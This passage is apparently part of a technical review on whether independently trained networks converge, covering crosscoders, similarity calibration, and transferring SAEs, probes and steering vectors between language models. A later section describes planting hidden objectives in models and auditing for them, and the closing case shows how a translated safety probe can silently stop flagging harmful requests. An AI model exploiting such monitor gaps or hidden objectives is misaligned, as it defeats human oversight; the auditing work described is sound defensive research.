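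Crosscoders can also undercount shared features, despite their bias towards sharing. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a penalty on total activation can make shared features look exclusive to one model.

### When each model selects features alone

Ognev and colleagues answer the objection by removing the joint selection after training. If joint selection alone made the features agree, the agreement should disappear when each model's encoder selects its own 128 features. In SPARC, the median correlation fell from 0.937 to 0, although features that all four models used often still agreed. In SharedSAE, it fell only from 0.901 to 0.785. On an average token, the four models independently selected 59 features in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

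The test removes the vote, but the encoders had already learned to select features that also suited the other models, and the loss had rewarded them for producing interchangeable lists. In a smaller experiment, removing the reward for reconstructing other models lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the training objective, though much of it remained without that term.

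Adding a model to the frozen dictionary is a stricter test, because the features can't change to fit the new model. But the new model's encoder still learns to reproduce them, much like thousands of linear probes trained together. If it succeeds, the new model contains the information needed to tell when each feature should be active. The model may not use these features in its own computation, though, and an SAE trained on that model alone may not find them. Two encoders could also activate the same feature by detecting different properties that always occur together, as in Smith and colleagues' coloured digits.

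The high explained variance also does not rule out important differences, because a feature can strongly affect behaviour while hardly affecting reconstruction, as Kassem and colleagues found. Ognev and colleagues looked for features that only one of their four models responded to, and confirmed just 24 out of 32,768. The four models, which come from different developers, may really differ that little, but a dictionary trained to make its features interchangeable would probably contain few exclusive ones anyway.

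## Why independently trained networks might converge, and how convergence is measured

Separately trained networks can often be stitched together well and share many features, although their algebra doesn't require it. Four factors might make them similar, but each explains only part of the similarity.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Independently trained networks might converge because they learn from data with much the same statistics. "Thunder" and "lightning" often occur together in English, so any good model of English has to reflect this, whatever its architecture. The argument extends to models trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, if both describe the same world, but only for information that appears in both. For example, a caption may give the model of a car but not the angle from which it was photographed.

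A shared task also constrains what networks represent. A network that tells roses from tulips has to give them different activations at every layer, because later layers can't recover a difference that an earlier one has removed. But the task doesn't determine which difference the network uses. For example, Smith and colleagues' digit networks classified the same images by colour or by shape.

Training also favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, often because of weight decay, which penalises large weights. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, measured its effect in linear autoencoders, where one matrix compresses the input and another reconstructs it. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the output unchanged, so the task does not determine the geometry of the compressed representation. With plain gradient descent,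 none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or distances within a preset tolerance, however many examples they were trained on. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. The effect was weaker in image classifiers, where all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Finally, fewer solutions may be adequate as models improve. Each new task rules out some representations that were good enough before, such as one that stores only colour when the network must also name shapes. Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging On the Human Perception of Reality* connects this idea to the Anna Karenina picture, in which large networks are all good in similar ways and small ones are bad in different ways. More tasks determine what information a network must keep but not how it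 arranges that information, so convergence on a similar arrangement also requires a preference for simple solutions, or something like it.

### What theory proves

Some models turn an input x into a vector f(x), have a vector g(y) for each possible output y, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Language models usually compute next-token probabilities this way. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) show in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that a large family of these models is linearly identifiable, which means that if two of them give the same output probabilities for every input, their representations are the same up to a linear map.

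The core of the argument is short. Choose a reference output y₀. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), because the normalising constant cancels. If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, then

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

for every x and y. Suppose both representations have d dimensions. Pick d outputs and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, and the corresponding differences in the second model the columns of L′. If both matrices are invertible, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and so

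f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x),

with the same matrix for every input.

This argument holds only if the network has at least d + 1 outputs. A classifier with ten classes gives only nine differences, which is too few to determine a 512-dimensional representation. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The argument also applies only to the last representation, and the linear map can stretch the space, so angles and distances may still differ.

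The two models must also give exactly the same probabilities. Suppose two classifiers each place four classes at the corners of a square around the origin. The order around the square is cat, dog, car, boat in one and cat, car, dog, boat in the other. In both, f(x) is the unit vector pointing to the input's class, and g(y) is ten times the unit vector for class y. Each model then gives every wrong answer a probability below 0.005%, so their outputs are almost identical. But cat is opposite car in the first square and opposite dog in the second. An affine map keeps opposite corners opposite, so none can send every class in the first square to the same class in the second. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) similarly uses a growing scale factor to make the difference between two models' outputs vanish while their representations stay dissimilar.

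The implication is safer in the other direction, from similar representations to similar performance. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a bound on the error of a stitched network. Let R be the intact receiver's mean squared error on the task, and let E be the smallest mean squared error with which a linear map can predict the receiver's activations from the source's. Assume that changing the activations by some distance changes the output of the receiver's later layers by at most κ times that distance. Then the stitched network's error is at most

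(√R + κ√E)².

With R = 0.04, κ = 2 and E = 0.01, the bound is (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16. E is the error that direct matching minimises, and Insulla and colleagues relate it to kernel alignment, the uncentred form of CKA. So a close direct match guarantees a low stitching penalty if κ is small, but in a deep network κ may be so large that the bound is useless. Insulla and colleagues also note that networks can stitch well without having similar representations, as in Smith and colleagues' experiments.

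### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that deep networks are converging toward "a shared statistical model of reality", which they compare to Plato's ideal reality. They conjecture that models trained only on images of the world and models trained only on text descriptions of it will converge to similar representations of the world.

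Huh and colleagues' main evidence is that vision and language models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then measured the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. This is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other, averaged over all items. It is much like the neighbour overlap that Moschella and colleagues used for words. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap was higher for more capable language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear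 Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) reports that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports convergence in models that predict how a scene will change, though the architecture limited it.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, dispute the inference that models' representations reflect reality because they agree. They use an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, correlation alone can't settle whether it represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Finding the same state in two models wouldn't settle it either. Landau and Keren argue that one has to find out how the rest of the system uses the state. The weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop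 similar useful structures, avoids this problem.

### Coarse and fine neighbours

In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some may have little to do with it. Two models can agree on them because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million captioned images. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. With more pictures to choose from, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

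The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. It also stayed stable with ten neighbours for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not the arrangement within them. They also found that the benefit of stronger language models levels off among recent ones.

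Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection tests finer distinctions, so they attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale. When they enlarged a set from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap at ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 for vision–language pairs. But it fell more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. Networks that differ only in seed can therefore agree in fine detail, but the evidence for such agreement across kinds of data is weak.

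### Calibrating the scores

Larger models can also score higher without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes.

Wide representations compared on few inputs have some similarity by chance, even if they are unrelated. Shi and colleagues give the average linear CKA after random pairing as √(P_A·P_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and P_A and P_B are the representations' effective dimensions, which give less weight to directions with little variation. With 1,024 inputs, the average is 0.10 for two representations of effective dimension 100 and 0.39 for two of effective dimension 400. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width.

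The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. There are 144 pairs of layers between two 12-layer models and 1,024 between two 32-layer models, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by measuring what the same procedure gives when the inputs don't correspond:

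1. Compute the score for the real pairs of pictures and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and compute the score again. If the score is a maximum over layers, use the same shuffle for every layer and take the maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take as the threshold τ the score 95% of the way up the list.
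5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real score, or 0 if s is below τ.

A perfect score remains 1, and unrelated representations get a score above 0 at most 5% of the time.

Suppose a small pair of models has a real score of 0.50, and the highest of 19 shuffled scores is 0.30. The threshold is the nineteenth of all 20 scores in ascending order, which is 0.30, so the calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.29. A larger pair has a real score of 0.60, but its highest shuffled score is 0.44, so its calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), also about 0.29. The increase in the raw score suggests that larger models converge, but it disappears after calibration.

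Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They also found no agreement between models on the distances between nearby inputs. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis and compatible with it, since networks that matched in overall geometry would also match in neighbours. Given Koepke and colleagues' results, "neighbours" here means the nearest 1% of a small collection.

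### Which inputs are connected, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The contrast could therefore be between structure (which inputs are connected) and geometry (how far apart they are), rather than between local and global.

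To separate the two, they needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs into one network with the smallest total length. For n inputs it has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. They also made stricter versions of this score and of neighbour overlap, in which each shared link counts for

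exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models after rescaling and τ is now a tolerance. If the lengths differ by 5%, the link counts for 0.95 at τ = 1 but only 0.008 at τ = 0.01.

After calibration, neighbour overlap and tree overlap generally increased with the models' capability. As the tolerance shrank, the scores fell and the trends flattened. You et al. conclude that networks converge on structure at both scales, and much less on geometry. Their smallest tolerance, τ = 0.0001, is probably too strict, because even a 0.1% difference in length reduces a link's weight almost to zero.

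Shi and colleagues question whether the minimum spanning tree captures global structure. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the input's shortest possible link. In their tests, these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap mostly reflects how often the models agree on an input's single nearest neighbour. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this excess grew with model size.

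Differences in training objectives can in principle make networks agree on structure but disagree on geometry. Shi and colleagues prove this for two idealised learners that place related inputs close together. With enough data, the two learners order all distances the same way, but a squared distance D in one becomes 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a setting of the objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The neighbours stay the same, but CKA falls below 1. This kind of curved relation does not fully account for the differences between real vision and language models. After Shi and colleagues allowed for an affine relation between the two models' squared distances, allowing a curved one explained only about 0.1% more of the difference.

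### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can hide convergence, because the highest real score and the highest chance score may come from different layers.

| | Layer A, real score | Layer B, real score | Layer B, chance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The highest real score rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the chance scores serve as thresholds, the highest threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.50, so the calibrated maximum falls from 0.29 (0.20/0.70) to 0.20 (0.10/0.50). But layer A's score, calibrated on its own, rises from 0.44 (0.40/0.90) to 0.56 (0.50/0.90).

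The test compared four families of language models with a set of vision models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

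The trend held only in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the chance score. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

Their evidence has gaps too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to their prediction. Even the trend in neighbour overlap, which survived calibration, can depend on how one prepares the activations. Huh and colleagues' procedure limits extreme values before comparing models. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

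### Neighbours, distances and individual features

Two networks can have the same features and the same nearest neighbours but different distances. Suppose both have features for "animal", "pet" and "wild", with directions at right angles. In one network, the vector for a cat is (2, 1, 0) and the vector for a wolf is (2, 0, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. The other network gives less weight to "animal" and more to "pet" and "wild", so the vectors are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and the cosine similarity is 0.2. A truck has none of these features, and its cosine similarity with both animals is 0, so the cat's nearest neighbour is the wolf in both networks.

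Bangachev and colleagues generalise this example. They assume that an input has a few attributes, the same for every model, and that each model represents these attributes with its own directions and strengths, plus some noise. They prove that if the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the number of attributes two inputs share nearly determines whether they are close. Such models would place the same inputs near each other but at different distances, which is the pattern Gröger and colleagues found.

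Some evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on vision and language models. Similarity scores between models were typically higher for the SAEs' lists of active features than for the original activations. But these scores compare how each model relates inputs to one another, so they can't show that two SAEs contain the same features.

Two models can agree on neighbours, and even on every distance, without having the same list of features. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations can share fewer than half of their features, so two models can have a low feature match rate even if their latent spaces have fully converged.

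Agreement also varies by input. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on English words and found more shared neighbours for common words than for rare ones. The pattern was consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. If features behave like words in this respect, rare features will be the hardest to match between models. They are also the least likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained.

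## Reusing interpretability results on another model

Suppose a team has labelled thousands of features in one language model and trained probes on it, and then a new model replaces it. The team can translate its old results into the new model's latent space instead of starting again. Whether the translated results can be trusted depends on four conditions:

- The translation keeps the information that the result depends on. If the map merges formal and informal text, a probe for formality can't survive it.
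- The translated feature is active on the same inputs. A feature for legal text shouldn't become one for long sentences.
- The feature has the same effect on behaviour. If amplifying it made the old model refuse a request, amplifying it should make the new one refuse too.
- The new model has no important features that the old description lacks.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a translated feature might activate on the right passages but have no effect when amplified, because the new model's later layers don't use its direction.

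### Maps in both directions

Chen and colleagues worked with three pairs of language models, each consisting of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Let a be the smaller model's activation vector for a token and b the larger model's. They fit two affine maps,

up(a) = Pa + p and down(b) = Qb + q,

by minimising the average over tokens of

‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + α‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + α‖up(down(b)) − b‖².

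The first two terms are for direct matching, one in each direction. The other two form an inversion penalty, which pushes the maps to undo each other. Setting α to 1 worked well. A fixed layer in the smaller model was paired with the layer of the larger one that had the highest SVCCA score.

Stitching the networks together and measuring their next-token prediction loss tested whether the maps keep the information the models use. The percentages compare each stitched network with its intact receiver.

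| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, so percentage increases in the loss understate the damage. In GPT-2, stitching small into medium raises the loss by 0.31, which means the correct token's probability typically falls by a factor of e^0.31, or about 1.4. In Gemma, the loss rises by 0.92, so the probability typically falls by a factor of about 2.5.

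Chen and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the weaker model in each pair. This explanation fits GPT-2, where the stitched network does about as well as GPT-2 small, but it doesn't fully explain Gemma, where the stitched network does much worse than either model alone.

Mapping the 9B model's activations into the 2B model's latent space and back raises the 9B model's loss by only 13%. The smaller space can therefore hold most of the information the 9B model needs, so much of the 39% must come from what information the 2B model encodes there or how it arranges it.

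### Turning one model's SAE into another's

Because the maps are affine, they can convert a whole sparse autoencoder (SAE). Take an activation vector b from the larger model, map it down, apply the smaller model's SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. The encoder then computes

σ(W_enc(Qb + q) + b_enc) = σ((W_enc Q)b + (W_enc q + b_enc)),

which has the form of an ordinary SAE encoder on the larger model. The decoder works out the same way, so the four parts of the new SAE are

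W′_enc = W_enc Q, b′_enc = W_enc q + b_enc, W′_dec = P W_dec, b′_dec = P b_dec + p.

Each feature keeps its number, and therefore its label, without any further training. If the maps were exact inverses and translated every activation correctly, each feature would also be active on the same tokens as before.

The transferred SAEs reconstruct activations much less accurately in the new model than in their original one. The SAE for GPT-2 small left 11% of the variance unexplained in its own model and 39% in GPT-2 medium. The share rose from 21% to 42% for Gemma and from 17% to 52% for Pythia.

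Part of the reason is that a dictionary from a narrower model can't cover the wider model's whole latent space. Suppose the smaller model has two dimensions and the larger has three, with

up(x, y) = (x, y, x + y) and down(x, y, z) = (x, y).

Every transferred direction then has the form (x, y, x + y), so they all lie in one plane. The transferred encoder ignores the third coordinate, so it gives (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 8) the same feature activations and reconstruction. If the larger model has a feature that writes (0, 0, 1), the transferred SAE can't detect it.

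GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium has 1,024. The dictionary's transferred directions therefore span at most 768 dimensions, and at least 256 dimensions of GPT-2 medium's space don't affect any feature. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't help, because the limit comes from P and Q.

### A head start on training

The limit disappears if training continues on the larger model. Chen and colleagues started a new SAE on Pythia-160M from a transferred one. The new SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than an SAE that started from random weights. This comparison includes the computation for the stitch, which is about 1% of that for a full SAE run, but not the computation for training the smaller model's SAE or running the models to collect activations.

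For small dictionaries, training the stitch takes more computation than transferring the SAE saves. Transferred SAEs also inherit dead features from the original. In both Pythia and GPT-2, the fitted curves of error against computation fall less steeply when training starts from a transferred SAE than from a random initialization, so the advantage of transfer should shrink in longer runs.

The old labels may no longer fit after this extra training, so someone has to check each one. Features that start from a transferred SAE change direction less than features that start from random directions, but they still change. Similarity between the finished dictionaries isn't evidence of universality either, because a common starting point can keep two SAEs alike, as Brzozowski and Chung found for archetypal SAEs.

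### Which features survive the move

To compare individual features before and after transfer, Chen and colleagues calculated an attribution score for each token. They multiplied the feature's activation by the amount its direction raises the model's score for the actual next token, then correlated the attribution scores between the two models. A high correlation suggests that the feature is active in the same places and pushes predictions the same way, but the measure covers only the feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

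They also sorted features into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrote each sentence five times with the same grammar but different content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features active on all six versions, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, while features active on only some, such as one for food, counted as semantic. The sorting is imperfect because a feature for the word "but" counts as structural if every version keeps that word.

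Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while some semantic features transferred very well and others hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the maps are fitted. Structural features are active more often and account for more of the variance, so reproducing them lowers the squared error more. This is a problem for safety work, which mostly concerns specific and fairly rare content.

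A transferred feature can also keep its original function and gain a new one. One feature in GPT-2 small effectively switches off an attention head by directing the head's attention to the start of the text. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still did this to one head but had the opposite effect on another. Testing only for the expected effect would have missed the effect on the second head.

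### Probes

A linear probe on the smaller model gives an input the score w·a + c. To use it on the larger model, one applies it to down(b):

w·(Qb + q) + c = (Qᵀw)·b + (w·q + c).

The result is a linear probe on the larger model with a new direction and a new constant.

Chen and colleagues tested whether probes trained on Pythia-70M also work on Pythia-160M, using eight binary classification datasets. On average, a probe trained on the 70M model's full activations was about as accurate on the 160M model as a probe trained on the 160M model itself.

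They also built probes on 1 to 50 SAE features, choosing the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. When transferred without retraining, these probes usually beat probes on random features but did poorly on two kinds of data, code and language identification. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features restored nearly full accuracy, so the features still carried the information, but the old probe no longer combined them correctly. GPT-2 gave similar results.

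In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Even a probe that transfers perfectly shows only that the new model's activations contain information about the property, not that the model uses it.

### Steering vectors

Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Chen and colleagues computed a direction v for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on the other language. They scaled v to length 1 and replaced each activation h with

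h + (m − v·h)v,

so that its component along v always equals m, the average for text in that language. To transfer the vector, they multiplied it by P or Q, rescaled it to length 1 and measured m again in the new model. The method therefore still needs some text in the target language.

They then gave the two Gemma models English prompts that didn't ask for another language and counted how many answers were in the target language. The table shows nine of the 20.

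| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 60% | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

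Over all 20 languages, the 9B model answered in the target language 32% of the time with its own vectors and 22% with transferred ones. The change varied widely by language, and hardly any language had a moderate loss. The rate collapsed for Greek and Czech, barely changed for German, and was much higher for French and Italian with the transferred vector than with the model's own.

The languages that transferred well tended to be more common in OpenWebText, the mostly English collection of web pages used to fit the maps. A language that hardly appears there contributes almost nothing to the squared error, so fitting the maps does little to preserve its direction. Adding text in the rare languages might fix this, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

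Transfer worked less well for vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions, even between the chat versions of the two Gemma models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the special tokens marking turns in a conversation caused the problem. They computed these vectors at the end of a prompt, just after such tokens, but left special tokens out of the data for fitting the maps. Some instructions also had only about ten examples, so the original vectors were probably noisy.

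### From a base model to its chat version

Because a chat model largely shares its base model's coordinates, an SAE trained on one can be used on the other without any map. Kissane and colleagues (2024) tried this with several models. Mistral 7B's chat version had a loss of 1.70 with its original activations, 1.78 with reconstructions from its own SAE, and 1.80 with reconstructions from the base model's SAE. Transfer worked less well in the other direction, where the base model's loss was 1.51 with its original activations, 1.63 with its own SAE, and 1.79 with the chat model's.

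These figures exclude extremely large activations, such as those at the start of a text, which make up fewer than 1% of the total. The SAEs couldn't reconstruct them in the other model, and the errors spread to later tokens.

Transfer failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions. Later tests on fine-tuned models gave similar results, with SAEs working reasonably well on Mistral 7B and badly on Gemma 2B, although some individual Gemma features still seemed to transfer. A large difference between the base and fine-tuned weights is therefore a warning sign that takes little compute to check before running an SAE.

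Even where transfer succeeds, the base model's SAE may lack features that fine-tuning added. In Mistral's chat version, it explained 61% of the variance, compared with 69% for the chat model's own SAE. The loss differed by only 0.02, but this was measured on ordinary text, and fine-tuning might mainly change behaviour on requests that ordinary text rarely contains. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that many behaviours of interest first appear during fine-tuning. A description of the base model is least reliable for those behaviours.

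### Looking up concepts in a labelled atlas

If one dictionary has good labels, researchers could use it as a reference for many models. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, do this with a labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which they call a concept atlas:

1. Run 500,000 sentences through Gemma and through the new model.
2. For each sentence, keep the highest activation of every atlas feature and of every unit in the new model. Comparing whole sentences avoids having to align different tokenizers.
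3. Fit a matrix T that describes each unit of the new model as a combination of atlas features. The best results came from restricting T to the equivalent of a rotation for spaces of different sizes.
4. Choose the atlas features for a concept, such as "chess", and set them to 1 in a list q that is 0 elsewhere.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between q and each row of T. The resulting list of scores shows which units respond to chess, and also serves as a steering vector.

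The new model doesn't need its own SAE or labels. To test whether a translated feature is active on the same inputs as the atlas feature, Puri and colleagues ranked sentences by how well the new model's activations matched the translated feature, then compared the ranking with the sentences that activated the atlas feature. They did this for 100 randomly chosen features and several models, including GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

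In the main comparison, a sentence that activated the atlas feature ranked above one that didn't in 81 to 86% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Average precision, which measures how many of the highest-ranked sentences activate the feature, was only 0.36 to 0.49. That is far above the chance level of 0.046, but many of the sentences an auditor reads at the top of such a list won't activate the atlas feature.

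Scores were much higher in a test of finding the right unit. For each of 454 neurons in Llama 3.1, Puri and colleagues generated sentences about the neuron's concept, translated the concept through the atlas and checked where the neuron ranked. The average reciprocal rank was 0.97, so the right neuron nearly always came first. But they had kept only neurons that had reliable descriptions and were strongly activated by their own sentences. Their reported chance level, 0.015, matches a random ordering of 454 candidates, so each neuron was apparently ranked only against others that had passed the same filter. Finding the right neuron among all those in a layer, most of which are less clearly interpretable, would be harder.

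The choice of map strongly affected the score in this test. When the number of sentences used for fitting rose from 10,000 to 500,000, the unrestricted least-squares map fell from 0.85 to 0.03, while the rotation improved from 0.85 to 0.97. The rotation scored only 0.36 when fitted on 1,000 sentences, so the method needs a lot of text, though the text doesn't have to be labelled.

Translated steering vectors worked nearly as well as vectors computed in the new model. Puri and colleagues tested ten broad concepts, such as gardening and video games, at five layers of Llama. A language model judged whether each generated text expressed the concept. A score of 0 means no improvement over the unsteered model, and 100 means every text expressed the concept. Translated vectors averaged 32, and vectors computed in the new model averaged 38. At layer 19 the gap was larger, 37 against 51.

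These scores come from the best of several steering strengths, and the judge didn't rate whether the text still made sense. One steered joke about Reddit comments just repeated a line about not understanding the joke. The concepts tested are also common in ordinary text, so the scores are weak evidence about rare ones.

### Searching for what the atlas leaves out

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train an atlas, a crosscoder with 65,536 features, on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To attach a fifth model, they run the same text through all five and fit a linear decoder D that predicts the new model's activations h from the atlas's feature activations z. The atlas can describe the new model only in terms of features learned from the first four, so they then train a small SAE as a second dictionary on the remainder,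 h − Dz.

The atlas computes z from the original four models alone. A large decoder direction for "phishing" therefore shows that the new model's activations change consistently on text where the phishing feature is active in the original four, but it isn't direct evidence that the new model has a phishing feature. Ognev and colleagues make the related criticism that both atlas methods reuse labels without checking that the feature space is shared.

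Wu and Che built two atlases, one without Mistral and one without Qwen 2.5, and attached the missing model to each.

| Model | Role | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models in the atlas | used for training | 47–69% | 0.02–0.15 |
| Mistral | attached later | 41% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 | attached later | 27% | 1.04 |

The atlas fit Qwen much better when its training included Qwen, explaining 47% of the variance, so the poor fit comes largely from leaving Qwen out. Wu and Che interpret this as a measure of how much of Qwen is not captured by the other four models.

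To test the second dictionary, they gave Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives through small changes to their weights. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's epicycles, and to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the second dictionary's features by how much more active they were on texts showing the objective than on ordinary texts. In all six runs, covering both models and three seeds, a feature for the planted objective ranked first. On Mistral, the best such feature from an ordinary SAE ranked twelfth on average, and the best from a crosscoder trained on Mistral and Llama ranked ninth.

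Removing the top six directions while the model generated text lowered the rate of planted behaviour from 100% to 0%, although some answers became generic. This showed that the feature descriptions were tied to real effects. But the ranking depended on prompts that already brought out the objective, which an auditor who doesn't know what to look for doesn't have.

The remainder also contains more than the new model's peculiarities. The atlas fails to explain 31 to 53% of the variance even in the models it was trained on, so a feature can end up in the second dictionary because the atlas was too small or too sparse to include it. Its presence there doesn't prove that the other models lack it. Wu and Che warn of the opposite error, that a trait shared by all the reference models will look normal. If all four flatter their users, flattery will probably be part of the atlas, and an audit for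 unusual features will miss it.

Directions from the atlas also affected safety behaviour. Wu and Che found the atlas features most associated with refusing a request, decoded them into each new model and amplified them. Out of 100 harmful requests, the number refused rose from 28 to 58 in Mistral and from 74 to 98 in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. This is good evidence that some refusal directions carry over, but it doesn't show that they account for every mechanism behind the new model's refusals.

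### Case: a probe for harmful requests

A company that runs a probe on a small chat model to flag requests for help with a cyberattack might want to move the probe to a larger model from the same family. Chen and colleagues used ordinary classification datasets, so their results suggest what could go wrong with a safety probe but don't measure how often it would.

The company should begin with the text used to fit the maps. If the probe reads activations at the end of a user's message, the text has to include complete conversations with their special tokens. It should also include code and every language users write in, because these are underrepresented in ordinary web text.

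The company next needs to reset the threshold, which requires labelled requests run through the new model. Suppose the old probe raised an alarm for scores above 0, and the translation lowers every score by 2. Harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, so a measure based on ranking gives a perfect result, but a harmful request that used to score 1.5 now scores −0.5 and raises no alarm.

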